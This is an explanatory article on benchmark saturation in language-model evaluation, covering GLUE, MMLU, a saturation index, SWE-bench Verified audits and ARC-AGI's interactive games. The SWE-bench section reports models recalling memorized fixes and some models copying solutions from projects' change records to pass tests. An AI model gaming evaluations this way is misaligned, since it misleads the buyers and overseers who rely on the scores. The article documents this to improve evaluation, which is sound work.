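# Benchmark saturation, and testing language models by dialogue and repeated sampling

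## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it usually consists of a list of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually the percentage correct. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that every model gets the same fixed questions and the same marking rule. They are cheap and easy to repeat, and people base much of what they believe about which model is better on them. But they become less useful over time, because the best models soon score so high, and so close together, that their ranking means little. A percentage correct is also little help in judging whether a model contradicts itself from one answer to the next, or how often it goes badly wrong. These limits have led to interest in two other kinds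 of test. In interactive evaluation, the tester's next question depends on the model's earlier answers. In distributional evaluation, the tester collects many answers and estimates how often each kind occurs.

### From a pile of questions to one number

MMLU is a good benchmark to examine because almost every step in it is simple. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional practice.

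For each question in the test, a script builds a prompt, the text given to the model. The prompt starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question with its four options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The script takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and compares it with the key. The score is the percentage of correct answers across some 14,000 questions. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 89.8%, a figure based partly on what they call an educated guess.

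The grader is whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct. MMLU's grader is a line of code, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because free text is so hard to mark. Grading free text requires a person or another language model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe the routine at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. Staff write an open question and guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They test both on people or models and revise them over two or three rounds. A language model then grades the answers against the guidance. When a new system arrives, experts typically grade 50 of its answers by hand to check how closely the automatic grader agrees with them.

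Many benchmarks then average the scores from several tests. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) combined eight tests of English comprehension into one score, weighting them equally because they had no fairer scheme. One of the eight has 146 test questions and another has about 10,000, so one question in the smaller test moves the overall score roughly seventy times as much as one question in the larger test.

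In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST lists developers, companies that deploy models, outside evaluators and procurement staff as users of benchmark results. It recommends such tests particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money. Safety teams value the tests for their speed. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call question sets the broadest and fastest tool they have, though in a full assessment they would always combine them with slower methods, such as longer tasks or randomized trials.

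A buyer can easily read too much into benchmark scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines a company choosing between two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and 2.7 on a third. After calculating the margins of error, Miller finds that chance could easily explain both of Dreadnought's leads, but not Galleon's. The coding benchmark has only 164 questions, and the third consists of 250 questions translated into several languages, which makes it a smaller test than its total number of questions suggests.

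### One prompt, many possible answers

Part of that chance comes from the way a language model writes, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities. A small piece of software draws one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the software draws the token that marks the end.

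Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If the network's number for token *i* is *z_i*, then the probability of drawing that token at temperature *T* is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" a 30% chance at *T* = 1. At *T* = 2 the split flattens to about 60–40, and at *T* = 0.5 it sharpens to about 84–16. As *T* approaches zero, the chance of "yes" approaches 100%. In that limit the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

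The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. An early token can matter a good deal, since a response that happens to open with "no" will probably go on to give reasons for "no". A complete account of how a model responds to a prompt would list every possible response with its probability, which is called the model's output distribution for that prompt. A benchmark run that collects one answer per question takes a single draw from this distribution for each question.

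Greedy decoding does little to solve the problem. Outputs still vary somewhat at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). More seriously, changing the temperature can change the score. Miller imagines a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to certainty. Its average score is two thirds. Under greedy decoding, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the average rises to three quarters. The model is unchanged, and people who use it at temperature 1 still get a wrong answer one time in three.

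MMLU also scores only the model's most probable letter. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each earns full marks for the question, as does a model that gives the right letter 99%.

### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes back

A language model's outputs vary both because it receives different prompts and because it can produce different outputs for the same prompt. A model's prompt distribution is the range of prompts it receives and how often each occurs. The questions in a benchmark are at best a small sample from some such distribution.

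Miller writes the score on question *i* as *s_i* = *x_i* + *ε_i*, where *x_i* is the average score the model would get on that question over many attempts and *ε_i* is the luck of this attempt. With *n* independent questions and one answer to each, the variance of the overall score is

(Var(*x*) + E[*σ_i*²]) / *n*

The first term reflects differences between questions. The second, in which *σ_i*² is the variance of *ε_i*, reflects randomness in the model's answers to the same question. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance in a score based on one answer per question. Asking each question several times and averaging the results shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first.

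Benchmarks differ in how much of the variation in results is between questions and how much is between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's statistical work on benchmarks, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. One has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question and differed more from one question to another, while on the logic problems more of the variation was between repeated attempts at the same question. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this difference matters for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. A team can work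 around failures that always occur on the same identifiable tasks, but this is much harder when the failures change from run to run.

Repeating the questions, however, does not show whether they resemble the prompts that real users send. MMLU draws heavily on exam practice questions, which differ from what most people ask a chatbot. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that the questions they wrote themselves often became "exam-like" too, and less like the real use they cared about.

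### What drops out of the average

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 20 of which have wrong answers in the key, model A might score 97.0% and model B 97.5%. If both models answered the 20 faulty questions correctly and lost the marks for it, A made ten real mistakes and B made five. B errs half as often, which might matter a lot to a user. But the scores are only half a point apart, and a second run with fresh samples could well put A ahead. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are near the highest observed level and too close together to rank reliably. Papers often don't give readers enough information to judge such gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

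A benchmark score also leaves out whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together, whether or not they are. Imagine three towns, Arden, Brill and Corley, in descending order of population, and three yes-or-no questions: is Arden bigger than Brill, is Brill bigger than Corley, and is Arden bigger than Corley? One model answers yes, yes, no and another answers yes, no, yes, so each gets two out of three. The second model's answers are consistent, because they could all be true if Corley were the middle town in size, but the first model's answers couldn't all be true of any three towns. A static benchmark marks each question separately, and normally asks it in a fresh prompt without the model's earlier answers, so a model that contradicts itself between questions 12 and 340 loses only the usual mark for whichever answer is wrong.

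Accuracy also leaves out how severe each error is. Suppose two models each answer 490 of 500 questions about drug doses correctly, scoring 98%. All ten of model A's mistakes are small, such as 48 mg when the correct answer is 50 mg. Nine of model B's are similar, but the other is a tenfold overdose. The overdose is a gross error, an answer wrong or harmful enough to cross a severity threshold that the tester has stated. The Princeton researchers object to accuracy because it counts a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each. The test might also have missed model B's overdose. If it occurs once in 5,000 responses, a test that collects 500 answers will most likely miss it. Greedy decoding could keep it from appearing however many times the tester repeats the question, because the software never picks the less probable tokens that lead to it.

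### How GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU filled up

Benchmark saturation predates chatbots. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled nine tests of English comprehension, kept some of the answer keys private, and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by their average score. Researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in their field, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The best average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put non-experts, given brief instructions and 20 examples per task, at 87.1. About six weeks later, a model scored 88.4. That score did not show that models understood English as well as those people did, because on GLUE's separate diagnostic set, which probes things like negation and quantifiers, models reached only 0.42 on a scale where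 human annotators had averaged 0.80.

SuperGLUE was the harder replacement for GLUE. In 2019 its best baseline model scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people, and Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close. About a year later, Hendrycks and colleagues described performance on it as essentially human-level and proposed MMLU as a benchmark more likely to last. The best model they tested on MMLU scored 48.9%. In Bowman and Schiefer's interview *Intelligence Testing*, Bowman, who had worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, could not name a test that was at once unsaturated, related to a model's practical usefulness, and comparable across laboratories. At the time of the interview, some broad benchmarks still had room for higher scores. MMLU later became saturated too. Ulurmak and Kurban report that its top scores had bunched together before its successor, MMLU-Pro, introduced harder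 questions.

Dialogue researchers had long tested their systems in conversation, but the call to test language models in general that way dates from about 2021. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed that people write questions to fool a live model while other people check that the questions are fair. Models that scored above 90% on older fixed tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not pass 50% on later rounds of questions written this way. Each round still produces a fixed set of questions, so this was only a partial move toward testing in conversation. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) scored the exchange itself in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four models to chat, answer questions, solve crosswords, summarize texts or write metaphors, and they measured how the work went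 and what the users thought of it, as well as the final product. The models, variants of GPT-3 and a contemporary, are long out of date. Still, the model that did worst on non-interactive measures sometimes did as well as or better than the others when a person worked with it.

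## How sixty benchmarks lost their power to rank models

GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU are well-known examples of saturation, but three benchmarks are too few to show how common it is or what causes it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation across 60 text benchmarks and classes 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends a good deal on how the paper measures saturation.

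### Saturation, stagnation and the index

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are too close together to rank and are near the ceiling, the highest score that seems attainable. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top scores are close together but not near the ceiling. For example, five models might all score about 40% because they share some weakness. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example in conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

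The definition does not include human performance. Good human baselines are often missing, and models that all outperform people can still have scores different enough to rank them.

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues start from a benchmark's public leaderboard and take the highest score, *s_1*, and the fifth-highest, *s_5*, both as fractions. They then compare the gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. For a score *s* on *n* independent questions, the usual standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root, which they call the effective test size. That gives

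SE = √( [*s_1*(1 − *s_1*) + *s_5*(1 − *s_5*)] / √*n* )

*R* = (*s_1* − *s_5*) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The saturation index, *S*, equals 1 when the first and fifth models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 and above very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

Suppose the top score on a 1,000-question benchmark is 93% and the fifth-highest is 90%. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.1551 / 31.6), or 7.0 percentage points. *R* is then 0.43 and *S* is about 0.83, which is high. If the full test size replaced its square root, the standard error would be √(0.1551 / 1,000), or about 1.25 points. *R* would rise to 2.4 and *S* would drop to about 0.003, which is very low.

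Statisticians would normally accept a gap of 2.4 standard errors as real, since the usual threshold is 1.96. So the same scores can suggest that a benchmark has almost lost its power to rank models or that it ranks them well, depending on whether the standard error is calculated from the square root of the number of questions or from the number itself. Sampling theory doesn't justify using the square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose it as a compromise, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full number would give the largest ones tiny standard errors.

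Akhtar and colleagues also checked how much the choice matters by using the full test size instead. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. They note that most of the labels that changed moved to a neighboring one. In the worked example, the label moves three steps, from high to very low.

They publish the figures for five benchmarks. The last column below applies the ordinary standard error to the same figures.

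| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *S* as published | *S* with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (regularly updated programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
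| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from experts) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

On MATH-500 and LiveBench, chance could explain the gap under either version. On LiveCodeBench, the first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, even though its published label is high saturation. Under Akhtar and colleagues' rule, the top models are statistically alike unless *R* exceeds 1.96. *R* is only 1.23 for Humanity's Last Exam, yet they write that the benchmark "retains strong discriminative power". Their description is more sensible than their rule, because an 11.4-point gap on 2,500 questions is 8.7 ordinary standard errors. In the worked example, the 3-point gap would pass their rule only if the benchmark had about 440,000 questions.

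Using the full test size would not fix the index, though. If five models had exactly equal ability and their scores differed only by independent luck, the best and worst would be about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart on average, which makes *S* about 0.07. A benchmark that could not separate its models at all would then be labeled "low saturation". With the square root of the test size and 1,000 questions, the same five models give an *S* of about 0.92. The square root detects real ties, but it also treats some models as tied when the benchmark can tell them apart.

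The index also measures only how close together the scores are, not how close they are to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far in place of the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest *S* of the five, although its top score is about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe its case as stagnation. The index is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how tightly their scores are bunched, but it is a much weaker basis for counting how many are saturated, including the count of 29 out of 60.

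### What the saturated benchmarks had in common

To choose the benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, issued between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard, then added a few from other sources to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions, and a second person reviewed each entry. The 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

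Of the 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the very high category. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than 60 months old and 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months. This trend is not statistically significant, and it comes from comparing different benchmarks at one moment rather than following them over time. Ulurmak and Kurban consider it an open question whether benchmarks now lose their usefulness faster than they used to, as many people in the field believe. They argue that answering it would take dated score histories with error estimates and a definition of a useful benchmark set in advance.

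Akhtar and colleagues then tested several features that people expect to protect a benchmark. One is keeping the test questions private so that they cannot end up in training data. Private and public benchmarks had similar saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of the 60 were private. Even if privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and privacy would seem to make no difference. The data support only the weaker claim that privacy does not guarantee protection against saturation.

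The comparison of answer formats is more reliable. It covers 28 benchmarks with fixed options, such as multiple choice, and 31 that require a free answer, and the two groups are of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between them. They also found no significant difference between 14 benchmarks built from templates, such as "What is the capital of ...?", and the 46 others (*p* = 0.10), though a comparison with only 14 templated benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.

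Expert authorship is the only safeguard with evidence in its favor. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had stayed unsaturated through long use. Akhtar and colleagues say in their abstract that expert curation affects resilience to saturation, but in the body of the paper they say only that it may help, because the groups they compare differ in age. MATH-500 is a counterexample in their data, since they list it as the work of experts and its index is 0.92.

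Finally, they put the properties together in a Bayesian regression, a statistical model that estimates how each one relates to *S* with the others held constant. Age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. Privacy, answer format and templates had no reliable link. Popularity, which they measured by citations and by appearances in developers' reports, added little after they accounted for age. The regression explains about 88% of the variation in *S*, but a model with this many predictors can fit 60 data points closely and still be of little use for predicting the saturation of new benchmarks.

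The result for test size has a more specific problem, because the number of questions is part of the formula for *S*. With the same scores of 93% and 90%, *S* is 0.94 for a test of 100 questions and 0.56 for one of 10,000. The link between larger tests and lower saturation is therefore partly built in, since larger tests can separate closer models as a matter of arithmetic. A regression on *S* mixes this effect with the empirical question of whether the top models' scores stay further apart on large benchmarks.

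### Too few questions, or too coarse a mark

A shortage of questions is still a real cause of ties. Using the ordinary standard error, a benchmark needs about 660 questions before a gap between 93% and 90% is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The top and fifth scores on MATH-500 were 99.2% and 98.2%, which would take about 980 questions to separate, nearly twice as many as it has. A gap between 97.5% and 97.0% would take about 8,200. Testers need fewer questions if they compare two models question by question, because some of the luck in which questions were on the test then cancels out. But halving the gap between models still roughly quadruples the number required.

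Pass-or-fail marking also discards information. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the questions but changed the marking. For each of four benchmarks, they took eight models with nearly equal scores and had a language model compare their answers in pairs, in a knockout tournament whose criteria became finer each round. For example, one task in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, is to write a function that checks whether three numbers are integers, and the finer criteria included whether the function rejects 3.0. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from comparing every possible pair, and required less than half as many calls to the judging model.

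Those correlations show that the tournament is a good shortcut to the ranking from all pairs, but not that its winners are better models, because the same kind of automatic judge produced both rankings. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the ranking from all pairs had a correlation of −0.57 with the original ranking by correct answers. Either the original order was mostly noise or the judge was rewarding something other than correct answers.

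### Years of tuning against the same target

Akhtar and colleagues put most weight on what they call exposure, in which developers repeatedly run the same benchmarks while choosing training data, settings and prompts. A team that tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted its choices to that benchmark, even if no question leaked. Because every developer does this, the scores converge.

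That explanation is plausible, and a link between age and saturation would fit it, but the link would also fit a much simpler explanation, that models have had more time to get better at the tasks in older benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. LiveBench also poses a difficulty for them, because it has the highest published index of the five benchmarks in the table even though its organizers update the questions regularly, which should make it hard to tune against. New questions may not be enough to prevent saturation if they are of a familiar kind. Akhtar and colleagues nonetheless recommend regular updates, larger tests, published error estimates, and retirement rules that a benchmark's makers write at the start.

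Contamination, the more direct form of exposure, means that a model's training text included the test questions or their answers. Outsiders usually cannot search that text, so they look for signs that the model memorized the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes one method, which is to hide part of a benchmark question and ask the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models can restore missing answer options from MMLU far more often than they would by chance. Such results are good evidence that the questions were in the training text, but they don't show how many points the exposure added to a model's score, which is much harder to measure.

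### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, is the best-documented case of both contamination and faulty marking. It consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails unless the model has fixed the problem, and the other checks that everything else still works.

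Some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it in most announcements of new models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that pass only if a fix shares some detail of the original programmer's solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not mentioned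 in the problem report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior not described in the problem report. One such task came from a change that fixed three separate problems, but the model receives a description of only one and must pass tests for all three.

The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be around 84%, not far above the best score at the time. Scores would then level off because of flawed tasks rather than because models had mastered the work. OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks because models had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the 362 tasks that it did not audit.

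Some models still passed the unfair tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report does not specify. The model's written reasoning includes the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software introduced it, information that appears in the project's release notes.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. OpenAI, whose own models compete on the benchmark's leaderboard, published these as examples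 and did not estimate how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models for leakage by giving them a task's number and small pieces of its description. Human experts then checked the replies for details that were not in the prompt. Each model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. The threshold was low, since naming the file that needs changing could count, and someone who knows the project well might guess that. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

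In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the code without changing what it does, to measure how much familiarity with it helped the models. They reworded the problem reports, reordered the contents of files, rewrote passages near the fault, and renamed files and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They ran the original tests on the reordered and rewritten code to make sure that the fault was still there and that everything else still worked. The success rates of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

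Disguised code might just be harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks that were newer than the models. There the models took more steps, but their success rate held up. This is strong evidence that familiarity raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified, though the newer tasks came from a different collection and the models were mostly small, cheap ones. Not all of that familiarity is cheating. A programmer who has worked for years with Django, one of the 12 projects, also finds things in it faster, and a company that uses Django benefits from that. The score is misleading when a buyer uses it to predict how a model will do on private code that no model has seen.

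Some benchmark questions contained their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of successful fixes, in which about a third of the solutions were already in the problem report or its comments. The paper proposes treating the same solution across many separate sessions as another sign that a model has memorized it. That sign would need careful interpretation, since a simple bug may have only one sensible fix.

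OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If both figures are right, the best model must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes, and human reviewers found them to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Copying may explain more of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.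 Faults in a benchmark can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and a reader can't tell which has happened from the total score alone.

Some developers now try to correct for this. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization before releasing its model Opus 4.7, and excluded the suspect ones from its headline scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of audits and leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. These disclosures would have helped with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had selected that benchmark's tasks itself, but still took a year and a half to document the flaws.

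### When the models have mastered the task

The remaining explanation for a saturated benchmark is that the models can do what it tests, which Akhtar and colleagues stress is good news. They call saturation neutral, and say that if a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability, a cluster of scores near the top may mean that models have acquired that ability. The benchmark's makers can then retire it, though it might still be useful for checking that new models have not lost the ability.

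Models may have reached the top of MATH-500 by mastering its problems. The best model in the original 2021 paper scored 6.9%, and by 2025 the top five all scored above 98%. With scores that high, few of the questions can be faulty unless the models had memorized the faulty answers. But Akhtar and colleagues also list contamination as a known problem with MATH-500, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from mastery. New problems of the same difficulty would be a better test.

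Models can master a benchmark without scoring near 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to different types of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum, as were Natural Questions and QuAC, two sets of questions that are often ambiguous. Majumdar attributes this to a ceiling on every task, equal to the share of the uncertainty about the right answer that the prompt removes. An arithmetic problem removes all of it, but a request for a short story leaves much to the reader's taste, which no model can work out from the prompt.

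On this account, a plateau at 70% could be as final as one at 99%. The pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if the graders were inconsistent or the answer keys were poor, and a later model could still score well above the others. Telling these cases apart takes a task-by-task audit like OpenAI's, and few benchmarks get one. Akhtar and Reuel worry most about saturated benchmarks with known faults, particularly where regulators rely on fixed lists of tests that they cannot update quickly. Officials can wrongly conclude from high scores on such a benchmark that a question about what models can do is settled.

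## ARC-AGI: from fixed puzzles to interactive games

Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the expert-written benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated through long use. That was no longer true by November 2026, when ARC Prize's *Results*, the official table of scores, had ten entries tied at 98.5% on the first version and the top five scores on the second within two points of one another. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with games in which each move changes what the model sees next. If interaction delays saturation, the effect should be visible across the three versions, because the researcher François Chollet helped design them all and their purpose stayed much the same.

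### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each task consists of a few pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be to fill in every closed outline. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. The tasks need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as symmetry and the fact that objects hold together. Every task has its own rule and the official test tasks are private, so memorized answers should be of little use.

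The puzzles stayed hard for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark and its prize competitions, recounts the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Language models that answered straight away did badly, however large they were. Scores rose sharply only with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024.

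ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format and harder rules. People take about five minutes on an average task, compared with half a minute on the original. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper from that May, says the tasks were also chosen to resist brute-force search, and reports a score of 3% for o3. In a slightly later table, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, o3 at a high reasoning setting scored 6.5% and Claude Opus 4 led with 8.6%. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November.

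Small systems improved almost as much. Entries in the foundation's competition have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

The foundation suspects that some of this rise came from preparation for the test. Keeping the test tasks private does not help much if a developer can produce millions of similar ones. A model can invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The developer can then train it on the reasoning that worked and repeat the process. As evidence, the foundation cites a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's color code. It had clearly seen ARC material in training. It is unknown how much this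 raised its score, and a person who practiced on thousands of these puzzles would also get better at them.

### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and replies with an action, which can be one of up to five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. The game returns the next grid, and nothing moves while the model is thinking. At launch, the instructions were little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They did not explain what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning.

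One of the games, known only by the code name tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to learn by trial and error which cells respond to the keys, what the guards do and where the patrols go next. Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation ran programs that pressed keys at random, up to a million steps at a time, to make sure that a player could almost never win a level after the first by luck.

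A grid puzzle gives all the information at once, while a player of one of these games has to find it by exploring. Two models that start from the same grid soon see different ones because they make different moves. But every model plays the same games, and the same moves always have the same results. Interaction therefore adds exploration to the skills tested without adding new test material, and a fixed set of games can leak or become familiar just as a fixed set of puzzles can. This is less of a problem when an examiner makes up each question in reply to the last answer.

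### Scoring by the number of moves

The grader is a formula that compares the model with people. For each level, let *a* be the number of actions the model took and *h* the median number among the people who completed that level on their first encounter with the game. (With an even number of people, the foundation takes the higher of the two middle counts.) The score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

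A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and official runs stop at that point. A level the model does not finish earns nothing. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. (The foundation's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, though the formula as printed allows 132%.)

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, and the score for the game cannot exceed the total weight of the completed levels. A model that completes the first three levels at the human pace gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as the human on each level, it gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

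Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. A model that finished every level of every game in three times the human number of actions would score only 11%, although it would have worked out all the rules. A successor that needed 1.2 times the human number would score 69%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Many games had six or more successes. Some testers failed and others were slower than the median, so the average tester would score less than 100%, and a model that scores 100% is well ahead of an ordinary first-time player.

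### From half a percent to 100%

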